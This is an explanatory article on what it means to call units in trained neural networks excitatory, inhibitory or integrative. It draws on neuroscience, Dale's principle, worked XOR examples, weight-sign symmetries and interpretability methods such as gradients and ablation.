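# Excitatory, Inhibitory and Integrative Roles of Units in Trained Neural Networks

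## What does it mean to call a unit excitatory, inhibitory or integrative?

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many simple units, each of which turns several numbers into one and passes the result on. The idea came from the brain, where nerve cells, or neurons, receive signals from other neurons and send their own. Neuroscientists classify most neurons by their effect on the cells they contact. An excitatory neuron makes those cells more likely to send a signal, and an inhibitory neuron makes them less likely to. Neuroscientists also say that some neurons and brain areas integrate, meaning that they combine many signals into one result. Researchers who study trained networks have borrowed all three words for both single units and larger parts of a network. They use the words loosely, so two people can agree on every number in a network and still disagree about whether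 a given unit is excitatory.

### How a neuron adds up its inputs

The voltage inside a resting neuron is about 70 millivolts lower than outside. Signals arrive at synapses, contact points where another neuron releases a chemical called a neurotransmitter, and each signal briefly shifts the voltage. An excitatory signal moves the voltage towards the threshold at which the neuron fires, and an inhibitory signal moves it away. The textbook chapter *Graded potentials* gives an example with a threshold of −55 millivolts, where the shifts have to add up to 15 millivolts at the start of the axon, the cell's output fibre, for the neuron to fire. When it fires, a brief electrical pulse runs down the axon to the neuron's synapses on other cells.

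According to Tuthill's textbook chapter *Summation of Synaptic Potentials*, a typical neuron in the brain or spinal cord receives signals from several thousand others, and a single input usually shifts its voltage by less than 1 millivolt. By these figures, more than fifteen excitatory inputs have to coincide before the cell fires, and more still if inhibitory inputs arrive with them. Inputs can add up across space, when different synapses are active at about the same moment, or across time, when one synapse is active again before its last effect has faded. Tuthill compares this to a vote in which the yes votes (excitation) have to outnumber the no votes (inhibition). Excitation and inhibition nearly cancel on average, so a change in either can start or stop the firing.

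### Dale's principle and its two readings

Excitation and inhibition are properties of individual synapses. Whether a neuron has the same effect at every synapse it forms is a separate question, and the usual answer, that it does, is called Dale's principle. In a lecture in the 1930s, the English physiologist Henry Dale asked only whether the transmitter at a neuron's peripheral ending might be a clue to the one at its central ending, and he never stated the principle. John Eccles and colleagues coined the name in 1954, when they suggested that motor neurons use the same transmitter inside the spinal cord as on muscle.

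According to *General Principles of Neuronal Co-transmission* (Svensson, Apergis-Schoute and colleagues, 2019), others took the principle to mean that each neuron has only one transmitter, when in fact most neurons release several. Eccles therefore restated it in 1976 to say that a neuron releases the same substance or substances at all its branches. This chemical reading of the principle remains a rule of thumb, but it has exceptions. Single neurons of the sea slug *Aplysia* hold different transmitters in different branches, and some dopamine neurons also release glutamate from only some of their endings.

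People who build model networks define the terms differently, by the sign of a unit's outgoing connections. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Dale's Principle as an Inductive Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, treat each neuron as either excitatory, with only positive connections to the neurons downstream, or inhibitory, with only negative ones. They trace this to chemistry, since a neuron that releases the same transmitter everywhere should have the same kind of effect everywhere.

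That step requires the extra assumption that a transmitter has the same effect on every cell it reaches. This often holds, since in vertebrates glutamate mostly excites and GABA mostly inhibits, but the effect also depends on the receiving cell's receptors. Svensson and colleagues describe a neuron in the feeding circuit of *Aplysia* that releases dopamine and GABA together onto a motor neuron, where the GABA strengthens the excitatory response. Some neurons of the mammalian brain release both glutamate and GABA. *Distinct release properties of glutamate/GABA co-transmission serve as a frequency-dependent filtering* describes this for inputs from the supramammillary region. Such a neuron could satisfy the chemical reading by releasing the same two substances at every ending, and still violate the reading about sign.

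### The artificial unit

An artificial unit keeps the adding and drops the chemistry. It takes in numbers *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, multiplies each by a weight, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed function *f*:

*a* = *f*(**w**·**x** + *b*) = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*)

The result *a* is the unit's activation. A larger input raises the sum if its weight is positive and lowers it if its weight is negative. The bias acts roughly as a threshold. The two choices of *f* that matter here are ReLU and tanh. ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, keeps positive sums unchanged and sets negative ones to zero, so *f*(*z*) = max(0, *z*). Tanh maps every sum to a value between −1 and 1 with the same sign.

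Suppose a unit has weights 1.5 and −1 and a bias of −1. For the inputs 2 and 1, the sum is 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, which ReLU leaves at 1 and tanh turns into about 0.76. If the second input rises to 4, the sum falls to −2, so a ReLU unit outputs 0 and a tanh unit outputs about −0.96. A biological neuron has no equivalent of a negative activation, since it cannot fire a negative number of pulses. When a negative activation passes through a positive weight, it lowers the next unit's sum.

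Units are arranged in layers. The units in a layer process the same inputs in parallel and pass their activations to the next layer. In a recurrent network, a layer also receives its own activations from the previous time step, so earlier inputs can affect later results. Training adjusts the weights and biases gradually until the network does its task well. Ordinary training does not require all the weights leading out of a unit to have the same sign. Wang and colleagues consider this a fundamental difference between the two kinds of network, since an ordinary artificial unit has positive weights to some targets and negative weights to others.

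### The parts of a language model

Image classifiers and recurrent networks fit this description fairly directly. Describing the transformer, the design behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, takes a few more terms. A transformer handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long vector of numbers for each position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, named this vector the residual stream. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the starting vector and the outputs of all earlier layers.

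Each layer contains attention heads and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. An attention head moves information between positions. It assigns an attention weight to each position it can attend to, and adds a weighted mixture of information from those positions to the current position's stream. Attention weights are never negative, so strong attention to a word is not in itself excitation. The direction of the effect depends on the matrices that turn the mixture into an output. The MLP works on one position at a time. In its classic form, each MLP neuron is a unit of the kind described above. The neuron scales its vector of outgoing weights by its activation and adds the result to the stream.

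After the last layer the model multiplies the stream by one more matrix to get a logit, or raw score, for every token that could come next. The softmax function then turns the logits *z* into probabilities that add up to one:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

Only differences between logits affect the probabilities in this formula. Suppose that two words have logits of 2 and 1, which gives them probabilities of about 73 and 27 per cent. A component that adds 1 to the first logit and 3 to the second raises the first word's logit but lowers its probability to 27 per cent. The component is excitatory for the logit and inhibitory for the probability, so anyone who calls it excitatory has to specify exactly which quantity they mean.

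*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) distinguishes components, the places in a network where computation happens, from features, the variables that its activations represent. Heads and neurons are components, while whether the text is in French is an example of a feature. A feature sometimes coincides with one neuron, but often it is spread over many. Researchers usually look beyond neurons because a single neuron often responds strongly to several unrelated things, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains. "Excitatory" and "inhibitory" can apply to features as well as to components. The standard test is ablation, which replaces an activation with something uninformative (zero, an average, or the value from another input) and lets the rest of the network run as before.

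### Three senses of two words

The simplest sense is *connection sign*. A connection is excitatory if its weight is positive and inhibitory if its weight is negative. The sign of one connection doesn't determine how the sending unit affects other units.

*Sign consistency* describes a unit, which is excitatory in this sense if all, or nearly all, of its outgoing weights are positive. Modellers apply Dale's principle in this sense. The Dale index measures sign consistency as the larger of the shares of positive and negative weights among a unit's outgoing weights, and runs from 0.5 for an even mixture to 1 for a single sign. *Learning in Deep Networks under Dale's Constraint* (2026) distinguishes sign consistency from connection sign by listing two separate requirements, that every synapse has a fixed sign and that all synapses from one cell have the same sign. It also requires that no unit's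 activity is negative. Without that requirement, even perfectly consistent weights would not determine the direction of a unit's influence, as the tanh unit at −0.96 shows.

A unit's *causal effect* is defined for a particular target and input. The unit is excitatory if it makes the target more active than it would be without the unit, and inhibitory if it makes the target less active. When the target is a possible output, such as a word's logit, an inhibitory effect is usually called suppression.

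A network of five units is enough to show how the three senses differ. Unit A is a ReLU unit with an activation of 1. It has four outgoing weights: +2 to unit B, −1 to unit C, −2 to unit D and +1 to T, the logit of a word. B, C and D are ReLU units with biases of 0, 3 and 4. T has a bias of 5 and no activation function, and its only other input comes from B, with a weight of −1. In the intact network, B is 2 and T is 5 + 1 − 2 = 4. Setting A to zero also sets B to zero and raises T to 5.

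| Target | Weight from A | Value in the intact network | Value with A at zero | Intact minus ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | +2 | 2 | 0 | +2 |
| C | −1 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| D | −2 | 2 | 4 | −2 |
| T | +1 | 4 | 5 | −1 |

A is excitatory for T by connection sign, because its weight to T is +1. It is neither excitatory nor inhibitory by sign consistency, because two of its four outgoing weights are positive and two are negative, giving a Dale index of 0.5. It is inhibitory for T by causal effect, because its direct effect of +1 is outweighed by its effect through B, which subtracts 2 from T, for a total of −1. If its weights to C and D were positive, A would have a Dale index of 1 and count as excitatory under Dale's principle, but its total effect on T would still be −1.

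The weights alone do not determine the causal effect, either. Suppose a unit E connects to B with a weight of −2, and on another input both A and E have an activation of 1. B's sum is now 2 − 2 = 0, so B stays inactive whether or not A is active. T is at 6 with A and at 5 without it, so A is excitatory for T on this input, even though the weights are the same for both inputs.

Experiments on mice have found the same gap between a cell's type and its effect. Chettih and Harvey (2019), in *Single-neuron perturbations reveal feature-specific competition in V1*, used light to make single neurons in the visual cortex fire and measured how the neurons around them responded. On average, the excitatory neurons suppressed other neurons. Khoury, Ferrone and Runyan (2025), in *Local Differences in Network Organization in the Auditory and Parietal Cortex*, stimulated excitatory neurons one at a time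 and compared every other recorded cell's activity in the third of a second before and after. In both areas, they found a narrow zone of raised activity around the stimulated cell and a wider zone of lowered activity beyond it. Most cells did not respond detectably. In the auditory cortex, excluding one marked class of inhibitory cells, they counted 9,690 pairs with a positive influence and 2,321 with a negative one, out of about 125,000.

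An excitatory neuron can lower a distant cell's activity by driving inhibitory neurons that connect to that cell, which is the route from A through B to T. The method cannot confirm this route in any particular case. Khoury and colleagues note that it captures the net effect of all the paths and generally cannot show which synapses carried it. The net effect is also not a fixed property of the circuit. *Feature-specific inhibitory connectivity augments the accuracy of cortical representations* reports that stimulating groups of similarly tuned cells in mouse visual cortex had opposite effects on the surrounding network depending on the size of the group, based on more than 1,000 groups in 15 mice.

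### Which way the subtraction runs

The last column of the table follows the convention that holds from here on:

ablation effect = target's value in the intact network − target's value after ablation

If we subtract the ablated value from the intact one, a positive result means that the component was excitatory for the target, and a negative result means that it was inhibitory. Barez and colleagues define the effect of an intervention this way, and *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) does the same for logits. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) instead subtracts the intact logits from the ablated ones, so a positive number there marks a word that the feature had been suppressing. The meaning of the sign also reverses when the measured quantity is the model's error. Ablating a helpful component raises the error, so subtracting the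 ablated error from the intact error gives a negative result.

Barez and colleagues define a unit's effect for each input and then average it over many inputs. Opposite effects can cancel in this average. Unit A has an effect of −1 on T for one input and +1 for the other, so its mean effect is zero, the same as that of a unit with no connection to T. Barez and colleagues also measure coverage, the share of inputs on which the effect passes some minimum size in either direction, which would distinguish the two units.

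In a language model, a feature's effect on the output can depend on the context. Hoang and colleagues studied this in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, using sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that break activations down into a large dictionary of features. They removed the same feature in many contexts and compared the changes in the logits. In one dictionary, 7,715 of the features selected for facts about cities and countries were active in enough contexts to analyse. Only five of these shifted the logits in the same direction across contexts. Another twelve shifted them along a common line, but in opposite directions in different contexts. The analysis found no pattern it could classify for 4,760 features, so much about their effects remains unknown, and all the dictionaries came from a single layer of one model. Still, features with one fixed effect on the output were the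 exception there, so a label such as "suppresses this word" should specify the inputs as well as the target.

### What "integrative" adds

"Excitatory" and "inhibitory" describe what a unit does to its targets, while "integrative" describes what it does with its inputs, so one unit can be both integrative and excitatory. In its weakest sense, "integrative" applies to every artificial unit, since each one computes a weighted sum and neuroscientists use "synaptic integration" for simply adding up signals in a cell.

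A more useful meaning of "integrative" is that no single input determines the unit's result. Compare two ReLU units whose inputs *x*₁ and *x*₂ can each be 0 or 1. The unit max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂) responds to either input alone. The unit max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1) has the same weights but a different bias, and it responds only when both inputs are present. "Integrative" can also mean gathering evidence over time or combining different kinds of information. Khoury and colleagues mean both when they describe the parietal cortex as an area that integrates across the senses and across time. A unit could be integrative in one of these ways but not another, so the term is informative only when the intended meaning is specified.

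## Can the units of an ordinary network be sorted into excitatory and inhibitory?

Some units might end up with outgoing weights of mostly one sign, even though ordinary training doesn't require it. Before calling such a unit excitatory or inhibitory, we need to know whether the signs reflect what the network computes or whether weights with different signs could compute the same function.

### Why a network needs negative weights

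Imagine a network in which no weight is negative and every activation function *f* is non-decreasing, meaning that a larger sum never gives a smaller activation. ReLU and tanh both meet this condition. If some inputs rise and none fall, no unit in the first layer can receive a smaller sum than before, so no activation in that layer can fall. The second layer then receives inputs that have risen or stayed the same, and the argument repeats up to the output. In symbols, if no component of **x**′ is smaller than the same component of **x**, then

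**w**·**x** + *b* ≤ **w**·**x**′ + *b*, and so *f*(**w**·**x** + *b*) ≤ *f*(**w**·**x**′ + *b*)

The biases can have any sign, because the same constant appears on both sides. Mathematicians call a function with this property monotone.

Wang, Powell and colleagues (2023) used this argument in *Why do networks have inhibitory/negative connections?* to prove that such a network cannot compute XOR (exclusive or), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. The output has to rise from 0 to 1 as the inputs go from (0, 0) to (1, 0), then fall back to 0 as they go to (1, 1). A monotone network's output cannot fall in that last step. If it is above 0.5 at (1, 0), it is also above 0.5 at (1, 1), so at least one of the two outputs is wrong by 0.5 or more, however many layers and units the network has. With weights of both signs, a large enough network can approximate any continuous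 function on a bounded range of inputs.

The proof applies to image classifiers too, because a convolution is a weighted sum with repeated weights, and max-pooling, which keeps the largest of several activations, is monotone. Wang, Powell and colleagues also showed that with two inputs and two classes, the boundary between the classes cannot form a closed loop around one class, and no part of it can slope upwards. The network therefore cannot classify inputs by whether *x*₁ is larger than *x*₂, which would require an upward-sloping boundary.

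The condition on *f* excludes GELU and SiLU (also called Swish), two functions that are common in language models. Both look like a smoothed ReLU, but they dip slightly below zero for moderately negative sums. On the left side of the dip, a larger sum gives a smaller activation, so increasing an input can lower a unit's activation even if the unit has no negative weights. Two SiLU units in a row can therefore compute XOR using only positive weights. The first unit's weights and bias can be chosen so that its activation is lowest when exactly one input is 1, and higher by the same amount when neither or both are. The second unit's weight and bias keep its sum on the left side of the dip, so its activation is highest when exactly one input is 1. A positive output weight and a bias then rescale the result to 0 and 1.

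Wang, Powell and colleagues describe jellyfish that also manage without inhibitory synapses, since all their synapses are excitatory. The jellyfish swim slowly while feeding and escape quickly when something strikes them. They switch between the two by changing the properties of their ion channels, which is closer to changing *f* than to changing a weight.

### One negative weight and a second output

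In a ReLU network, a single negative weight is enough for XOR:

*h*₁ = ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂)

*h*₂ = ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1)

*y* = *h*₁ − 2*h*₂

| *x*₁, *x*₂ | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | *y* | *y* with *h*₂ at zero | Ablation effect of *h*₂ on *y* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | −2 |

Unit *h*₂ is active only when both inputs are present, and it then lowers *y* by 2. Its only outgoing weight is negative. In this network, *h*₂ can safely be called inhibitory because it is inhibitory by connection sign, sign consistency and causal effect.

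Suppose the network must also compute AND, which is 1 only when both inputs are 1. Unit *h*₂ already computes this, so the second output needs only one connection, from *h*₂ with a weight of +1. Adding it doesn't change the unit's inputs or its effect on *y*. But when both inputs are 1, *h*₂ now lowers the XOR output by 2 and raises the AND output by 1, so it is inhibitory for XOR and excitatory for AND.

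The task doesn't settle the matter either, because another network gives the same four answers for XOR:

*y* = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) + ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁)

Here both hidden units have an outgoing weight of +1, so neither ever lowers *y*. All the negative weights are in the first layer. The two networks give different outputs between the four corners (at *x*₁ = *x*₂ = 0.5, the first gives 1 and the second gives 0), but training on the corners alone could produce either. Larger networks can also do the subtraction in different places. In *Hidden Monotonicity*, Zimmermann and Loho (2026) convert any ReLU network into two networks with non-negative weights and subtract one output from the other at the end.

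### The Dale index

If *p*₊ and *p*₋ are the shares of positive and negative weights among a unit's outgoing weights, leaving out any that are exactly zero, its Dale index is

*D* = max(*p*₊, *p*₋)

*Feature segregation by signed weights in artificial vision systems and biological models* (Ramos-Traslosheros and Ponce, 2026) uses this index to measure how closely ordinary image classifiers approach Dale's principle. It reports that more accurate networks tend to have a higher index in the output layer.

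In the first version of the XOR network, the only weight leaving *h*₂ is −2, so *p*₋ = 1 and *D* = 1, its maximum. The version with two outputs adds a second connection from *h*₂, with weight +1, which lowers *D* to 0.5, its minimum.

A high index can also arise by chance. A unit with one outgoing weight always has an index of 1. If signs are random, the average index is 0.75 for units with two outgoing weights, about 0.62 for ten and about 0.51 for a thousand. An index of 0.62 is unremarkable for a unit with ten outgoing weights but very unlikely to arise by chance for a unit with a thousand. The index also ignores the sizes of the weights, so *h*₂ would still have an index of 0.5 if its weight to AND were 0.001. It doesn't show which sign is in the majority either, because it is simply the larger of the two shares.

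### When a sign is only a convention

Tanh is an odd function, meaning that tanh(−*z*) = −tanh(*z*). If we reverse the signs of a tanh unit's incoming weights and bias, its activation changes sign on every input. If we then reverse its outgoing weights as well, the two changes cancel:

*v* tanh(**w**·**x** + *b*) = (−*v*) tanh(−**w**·**x** − *b*)

Suppose a tanh unit has an activation of 0.76 and an outgoing weight of 2, so it adds 1.52 to its target. After the reversal, its activation is −0.76 and its outgoing weight is −2, so it still adds 1.52. A tanh unit whose outgoing weights are all positive is therefore interchangeable with one whose outgoing weights are all negative. The Dale index is 1 in both versions, but a label based on the majority sign changes from excitatory to inhibitory.

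A layer of 100 tanh units has 2¹⁰⁰ versions of this kind, all computing the same function. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025), a survey of such equivalences, cites proofs that under certain conditions two tanh networks with the same function can differ only by these sign reversals and by the order of their units. The signs of a tanh unit's weights are therefore fixed, except that they can all be reversed together.

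A ReLU unit does not allow the reversal, because ReLU(3) = 3 but ReLU(−3) = 0. It allows only rescaling by a positive number, such as doubling the incoming weights and bias and halving the outgoing weights, which leaves every sign unchanged. Zhao and colleagues note that ReLU networks can have further equivalences that are harder to list. A simple case is a unit that never becomes active, since changing its outgoing weights does not affect the network's output.

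*Interfaces and Modules* (2026) adds that GELU, SiLU and the logistic function do not allow even the rescaling. However, the logistic function, σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*z*)), satisfies σ(*z*) = 1 − σ(−*z*), so we can reverse the signs of all the weights of a logistic unit if we add its old outgoing weights to the biases of its targets. Even the result of an ablation therefore depends on how we write the network. Suppose a unit has an activation of 0.75 and an outgoing weight of 2, so that it adds 1.5 to its target. Setting it to zero lowers the target by 1.5, and the unit counts as excitatory. In the reversed version, its activation is 0.25, its weight is −2 and the target's bias is higher by 2, so the total is still 1.5. Setting the unit to zero now raises the target by 0.5, so it counts as inhibitory. Replacing the activation with its average over many inputs has the same effect in both versions.

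This kind of ambiguity also arises in many current language models. Models such as Llama and OLMo use gated neurons, which *multiply* two weighted sums of the residual stream. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) describes the type called SwiGLU, whose contribution to the stream is

Swish(*x*_gate) · *x*_in · **w**_out

Flipping the signs of both **w**_out and the weights that produce *x*_in leaves the product of *x*_in and **w**_out unchanged, so an output vector that raises a word's logit could just as well have had the opposite sign. Even with fixed weights, *x*_in can be positive on one input and negative on another. The same neuron can therefore raise the logit in one context and lower it in another.

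### Conflicts that no reversal can remove

Reversing a unit moves minus signs between its incoming and outgoing weights but doesn't change the product of the weights along any path through it. In the XOR network, *x*₁ reaches *y* by two paths. The product is 1 × 1 = 1 through *h*₁ and 1 × (−2) = −2 through *h*₂. Reversing *h*₂ turns the second product into (−1) × 2, which is still −2, so the two paths have opposite effects on *y* whichever units we reverse. A network can also have many negative weights without such a conflict. Along a single chain with two negative weights, for example, raising the input never lowers the output.

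Wendin, Larsson and Altafini (2025), in *Computing frustration and near-monotonicity in deep neural networks*, measured how much conflict trained networks contain. They looked for the set of reversals, including reversals of inputs and outputs, that minimizes the total size of the negative weights. The frustration is the share of the total absolute weight that is still negative after these reversals. It is zero if every weight can become positive at once, which means that no two paths between the same units conflict. In the XOR network, the absolute weights add up to 7. Reversing *y* makes the weight from *h*₂ positive and leaves only the weight from *h*₁, of size 1, negative. The frustration is therefore 1/7, or about 0.14.

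For seven pretrained image classifiers, including versions of AlexNet and GoogLeNet, the frustration was about 0.4, compared with about 0.5 for random weights. It was also lower than in copies of the same networks with shuffled weights, by a small but statistically clear margin. The reversals are only a way of counting conflicts. Because these networks use ReLU, actually making the reversals would change what the networks compute. The search is approximate, since finding the true minimum is not feasible for networks of this size, and it leaves out the biases. Training made these networks slightly more orderly, but 0.4 is still much closer to the random value than to zero, at which all paths between two units would agree.

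Wendin and colleagues also computed the frustration for each of about 500 images, counting only the units active on that image. It was nearly always lower than for the whole network, so some of the conflict is between paths that are not active on the same image.

### Weights onto the final scores

The last layer of a classifier or language model has its own ambiguity, whatever the activation function. Suppose a unit with activation *a* connects to every logit, and we add the same constant *c* to all of these weights. Every logit then changes by *ca*. The softmax probabilities stay the same because the factor exp(*ca*) appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. The table shows an example for a unit that connects to four logits.

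| Change | Weights | Majority sign | Dale index |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +3, −1, −1, −1 | Negative | 0.75 |
| Add 2 to each | +5, +1, +1, +1 | Positive | 1 |
| Subtract 4 from each | −1, −5, −5, −5 | Negative | 1 |

All three versions give the same probabilities on every input, even though the unit looks mostly inhibitory in the first, purely excitatory in the second and purely inhibitory in the third. The probabilities depend only on the differences between the weights. The first weight exceeds the others by 4 in every version, so a positive activation makes the first answer more probable relative to the rest.

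Training does not pick among these versions at random. Classifiers and language models usually learn by reducing the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct answer. Write *p*ᵢ for the probability of answer *i*, and let *t*ᵢ be 1 for the correct answer and 0 for all others. The gradient of the cross-entropy *L* for the weight *W*ᵢ from our unit to logit *i* is

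∂*L*/∂*W*ᵢ = *a*(*p*ᵢ − *t*ᵢ)

The probabilities add up to 1, and so do the *t*ᵢ, so the gradients over all the answers add up to *a*(1 − 1) = 0. Each step of plain gradient descent raises some of the unit's weights and lowers others by the same total, so their sum does not change during training.

Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Mechanics*, derived this as one of several conservation laws of training. They also showed that under weight decay, a common addition that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, the sum decays exponentially towards zero at a rate that does not depend on the data. When they trained VGG-16, an image classifier, on the Tiny ImageNet dataset, the sums in its last layer followed the predicted curves almost exactly.

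Initial weights are usually random with an average of zero, so the sum of each unit's outgoing weights starts small and stays small. The positive and negative weights must then roughly balance in total size, though there can be many more of one than the other. For example, a unit that connects to 1,000 classes might have 950 negative weights averaging −0.02. These add up to −19, so the other 50 weights have to average about +0.38, nineteen times as large. The unit's weights are mostly negative, with a Dale index of 0.95, but its strongest effect is to promote 50 classes. A mostly positive unit with a few large negative weights is equally possible.

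This is only a tendency, because the initial sum is rarely exactly zero. Some training methods, such as the widely used Adam, also break the balance by scaling the step for each weight separately, so the steps no longer have to add up to zero. But an index for the output layer means little without the sizes of the weights. Subtracting the unit's average weight from each of its weights before counting signs would remove the arbitrary constant, though many small weights could still outnumber the few large ones.

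### What a label can apply to

Even where the sign of a weight is not a convention, it may change during training. *Feedback alignment in deep convolutional networks* (2018) tracked the signs of weights in an image classifier and found many still changing after 300,000 training batches. In experiments with AlexNet, *Polarity Is All You Need to Learn and Transfer Faster* (Wang, Powell and colleagues, 2023) found that most sign changes happened early in training, but some continued later. A label based on counting signs therefore describes a network at one stage of its training. However, these counts of sign changes include weights close to zero, which can change sign with almost no effect on the output.

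A label is easier to justify if it names a target. A ReLU unit's activation is never negative, so whenever the unit is active, its direct effect on a target has the sign of the weight between them. Unit *h*₂ directly inhibits *y* whenever *x*₁ + *x*₂ is above 1 and has no effect on *y* otherwise. This is also its total effect, because it has no other path to *y*. If a unit has several paths to its target, as unit A did in the five-unit network, the label must also name the inputs for which it holds. For tanh units and gated neurons, even the direct effect changes sign when the activation does.

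A unit can be called excitatory or inhibitory without qualification only if its effect has the same sign for every target and every input under discussion. Unit *h*₂ no longer met that condition once the network had a second output.

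## How do researchers find out what role a unit plays, and when are they misled?

A unit is inhibitory for a word if the word's score would be higher without the unit. Researchers can check this by reading the weights, estimating the effect from gradients, or removing the unit and rerunning the network. Any of these methods can give the wrong sign or miss an effect. These errors are easiest to see in networks small enough to work out by hand.

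### Reading the weights

Between adjacent layers, the weight itself shows the sign of the connection. In a transformer, most components are linked only through the residual stream, so the link has to be calculated. Suppose a neuron adds its activation *a* times the vector **w**_out to the stream, and a later neuron reads the stream with the weights **w**_in. The later neuron's sum then changes by

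*a* (**w**_in · **w**_out)

Researchers call the product **w**_in · **w**_out a virtual weight because it acts like a weight between the two neurons. If **w**_out is (2, −1, 0) and **w**_in is (1, 3, 1), the virtual weight is 2 − 3 + 0 = −1, so a positive activation of the earlier neuron directly lowers the later neuron's sum. To calculate a neuron's effect on a word's logit, researchers replace **w**_in with the word's column in the output matrix.

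When two units are connected through other units, we can multiply the weights along each path between them and add up the products. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) called these sums expanded weights and used them to study the image classifier InceptionV1, replacing each nonlinear step with the closest linear one. One unit received its strongest input from several units that tell black-and-white areas from coloured ones. The expanded weights, which reach one layer further back, showed that these inputs together make the unit respond when there is no colour in the centre of its patch of the image.

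Expanded weights can also cancel. InceptionV1 has boundary detectors, which respond where fine texture meets a smooth area, whichever side the texture is on. They combine units that respond to texture on one side with units that respond to texture on the other. A texture unit two layers back excites some of these intermediate units and inhibits others, so its expanded weight to the boundary detector is close to zero. Voss and colleagues point out that texture therefore seems to have no influence on the boundary detector, although it excites the detector in some images and inhibits it in others.

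The second XOR network, *y* = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) + ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁), has the same structure. The expanded weight from *x*₁ to *y* is 1 × 1 + (−1) × 1 = 0, but setting *x*₁ to zero lowers *y* from 1 to 0 when the inputs are (1, 0) and raises *y* from 0 to 1 when they are (1, 1). Voss and colleagues suggested looking at the gradient for a particular image, the largest gradient any image can produce, or the main patterns among the gradients for many images.

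### Estimating an effect from gradients

The gradient ∂*y*/∂*h*ⱼ is the rate at which a target *y* changes when the activation *h*ⱼ of unit *j* changes slightly on a given input. Multiplying it by the activation gives an estimate of how much the unit adds to the target:

contribution of unit *j* = *h*ⱼ × ∂*y*/∂*h*ⱼ

For *h*₂ in the first XOR network at (1, 1), this is 1 × (−2) = −2, which equals the ablation effect because *y* depends on *h*₂ along a straight line. Where the dependence is curved, the gradient at one point can be a poor guide. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, found the simple product noisy and used a method called Integrated Gradients instead. It moves the activations in steps from a baseline **h**′ to their actual values **h** and averages the gradient along the way:

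contribution of unit *j* = (*h*ⱼ − *h*′ⱼ) ∫₀¹ ∂*y*/∂*h*ⱼ (**h**′ + α(**h** − **h**′)) dα

The contributions of all the units in a layer then add up to the difference between the target's actual value and its value at the baseline. Melander and colleagues applied the method to ResNet-50, an image classifier, using 50,000 images and ten steps per image. ReLU keeps every activation at zero or above, but some contributions were positive and others negative, so a strongly active unit could be lowering the score of the chosen class.

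Gradients miss inhibition that keeps a unit fully inactive. Suppose a ReLU unit with no bias receives +3 from unit P and −4 from unit Q. Its inputs sum to −1, so it is inactive. A small change in Q leaves it inactive, so the gradient is zero and so is Q's estimated contribution. But removing Q would raise the unit's output to 3. Integrated Gradients can miss this too. If it scales P and Q up from zero together, the sum is negative at every step, so neither is assigned any contribution.

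### Removing a unit and choosing a replacement

Ablation avoids this problem because it runs the network with the unit's activation actually changed. The experimenter has to choose a replacement value *ã*, and there are three common choices:

- Zero ablation uses *ã* = 0.
- Mean ablation uses the unit's average activation over a set of inputs.
- Resample ablation uses the unit's activation on some other input, often a prompt with the same wording but a different answer.

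The choice can determine the result, as the first XOR network shows. In that network *y* = *h*₁ − 2*h*₂, and *h*₂ is 1 at (1, 1) and 0 at the other three inputs, so its average over the four inputs is 0.25.

| *x*₁, *x*₂ | *y* in the intact network | *y* with *h*₂ at 0 | Effect by zero ablation | *y* with *h*₂ at 0.25 | Effect by mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
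| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| Average | | | −0.5 | | 0 |

Zero ablation of *h*₂ raises *y* by 2 at (1, 1) and has no effect on the other three inputs. Mean ablation raises *y* by 1.5 at (1, 1) but lowers it by 0.5 on the other three, because it makes the inactive unit slightly active. Judged by mean ablation, *h*₂ is excitatory on three of the four inputs, and its average effect is zero.

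Both columns are correct, but they use different baselines. Zero ablation compares the unit with no activity. Mean ablation compares it with its own average activity, so an inhibitory unit that happens to be silent counts as excitatory. For any connection with weight *v* and no nonlinearity after it, the ablation effect is *v*(*h* − *ã*). If *ã* is the mean of *h*, this effect averages to zero whatever the sign of *v*. The signed average of direct effects under mean ablation therefore gives no information about a unit's role, but the effect on the inputs where the unit is most active does. Resampling *h*₂ at random from the four inputs gives the same averages as mean ablation here because *y* is linear in *h*₂.

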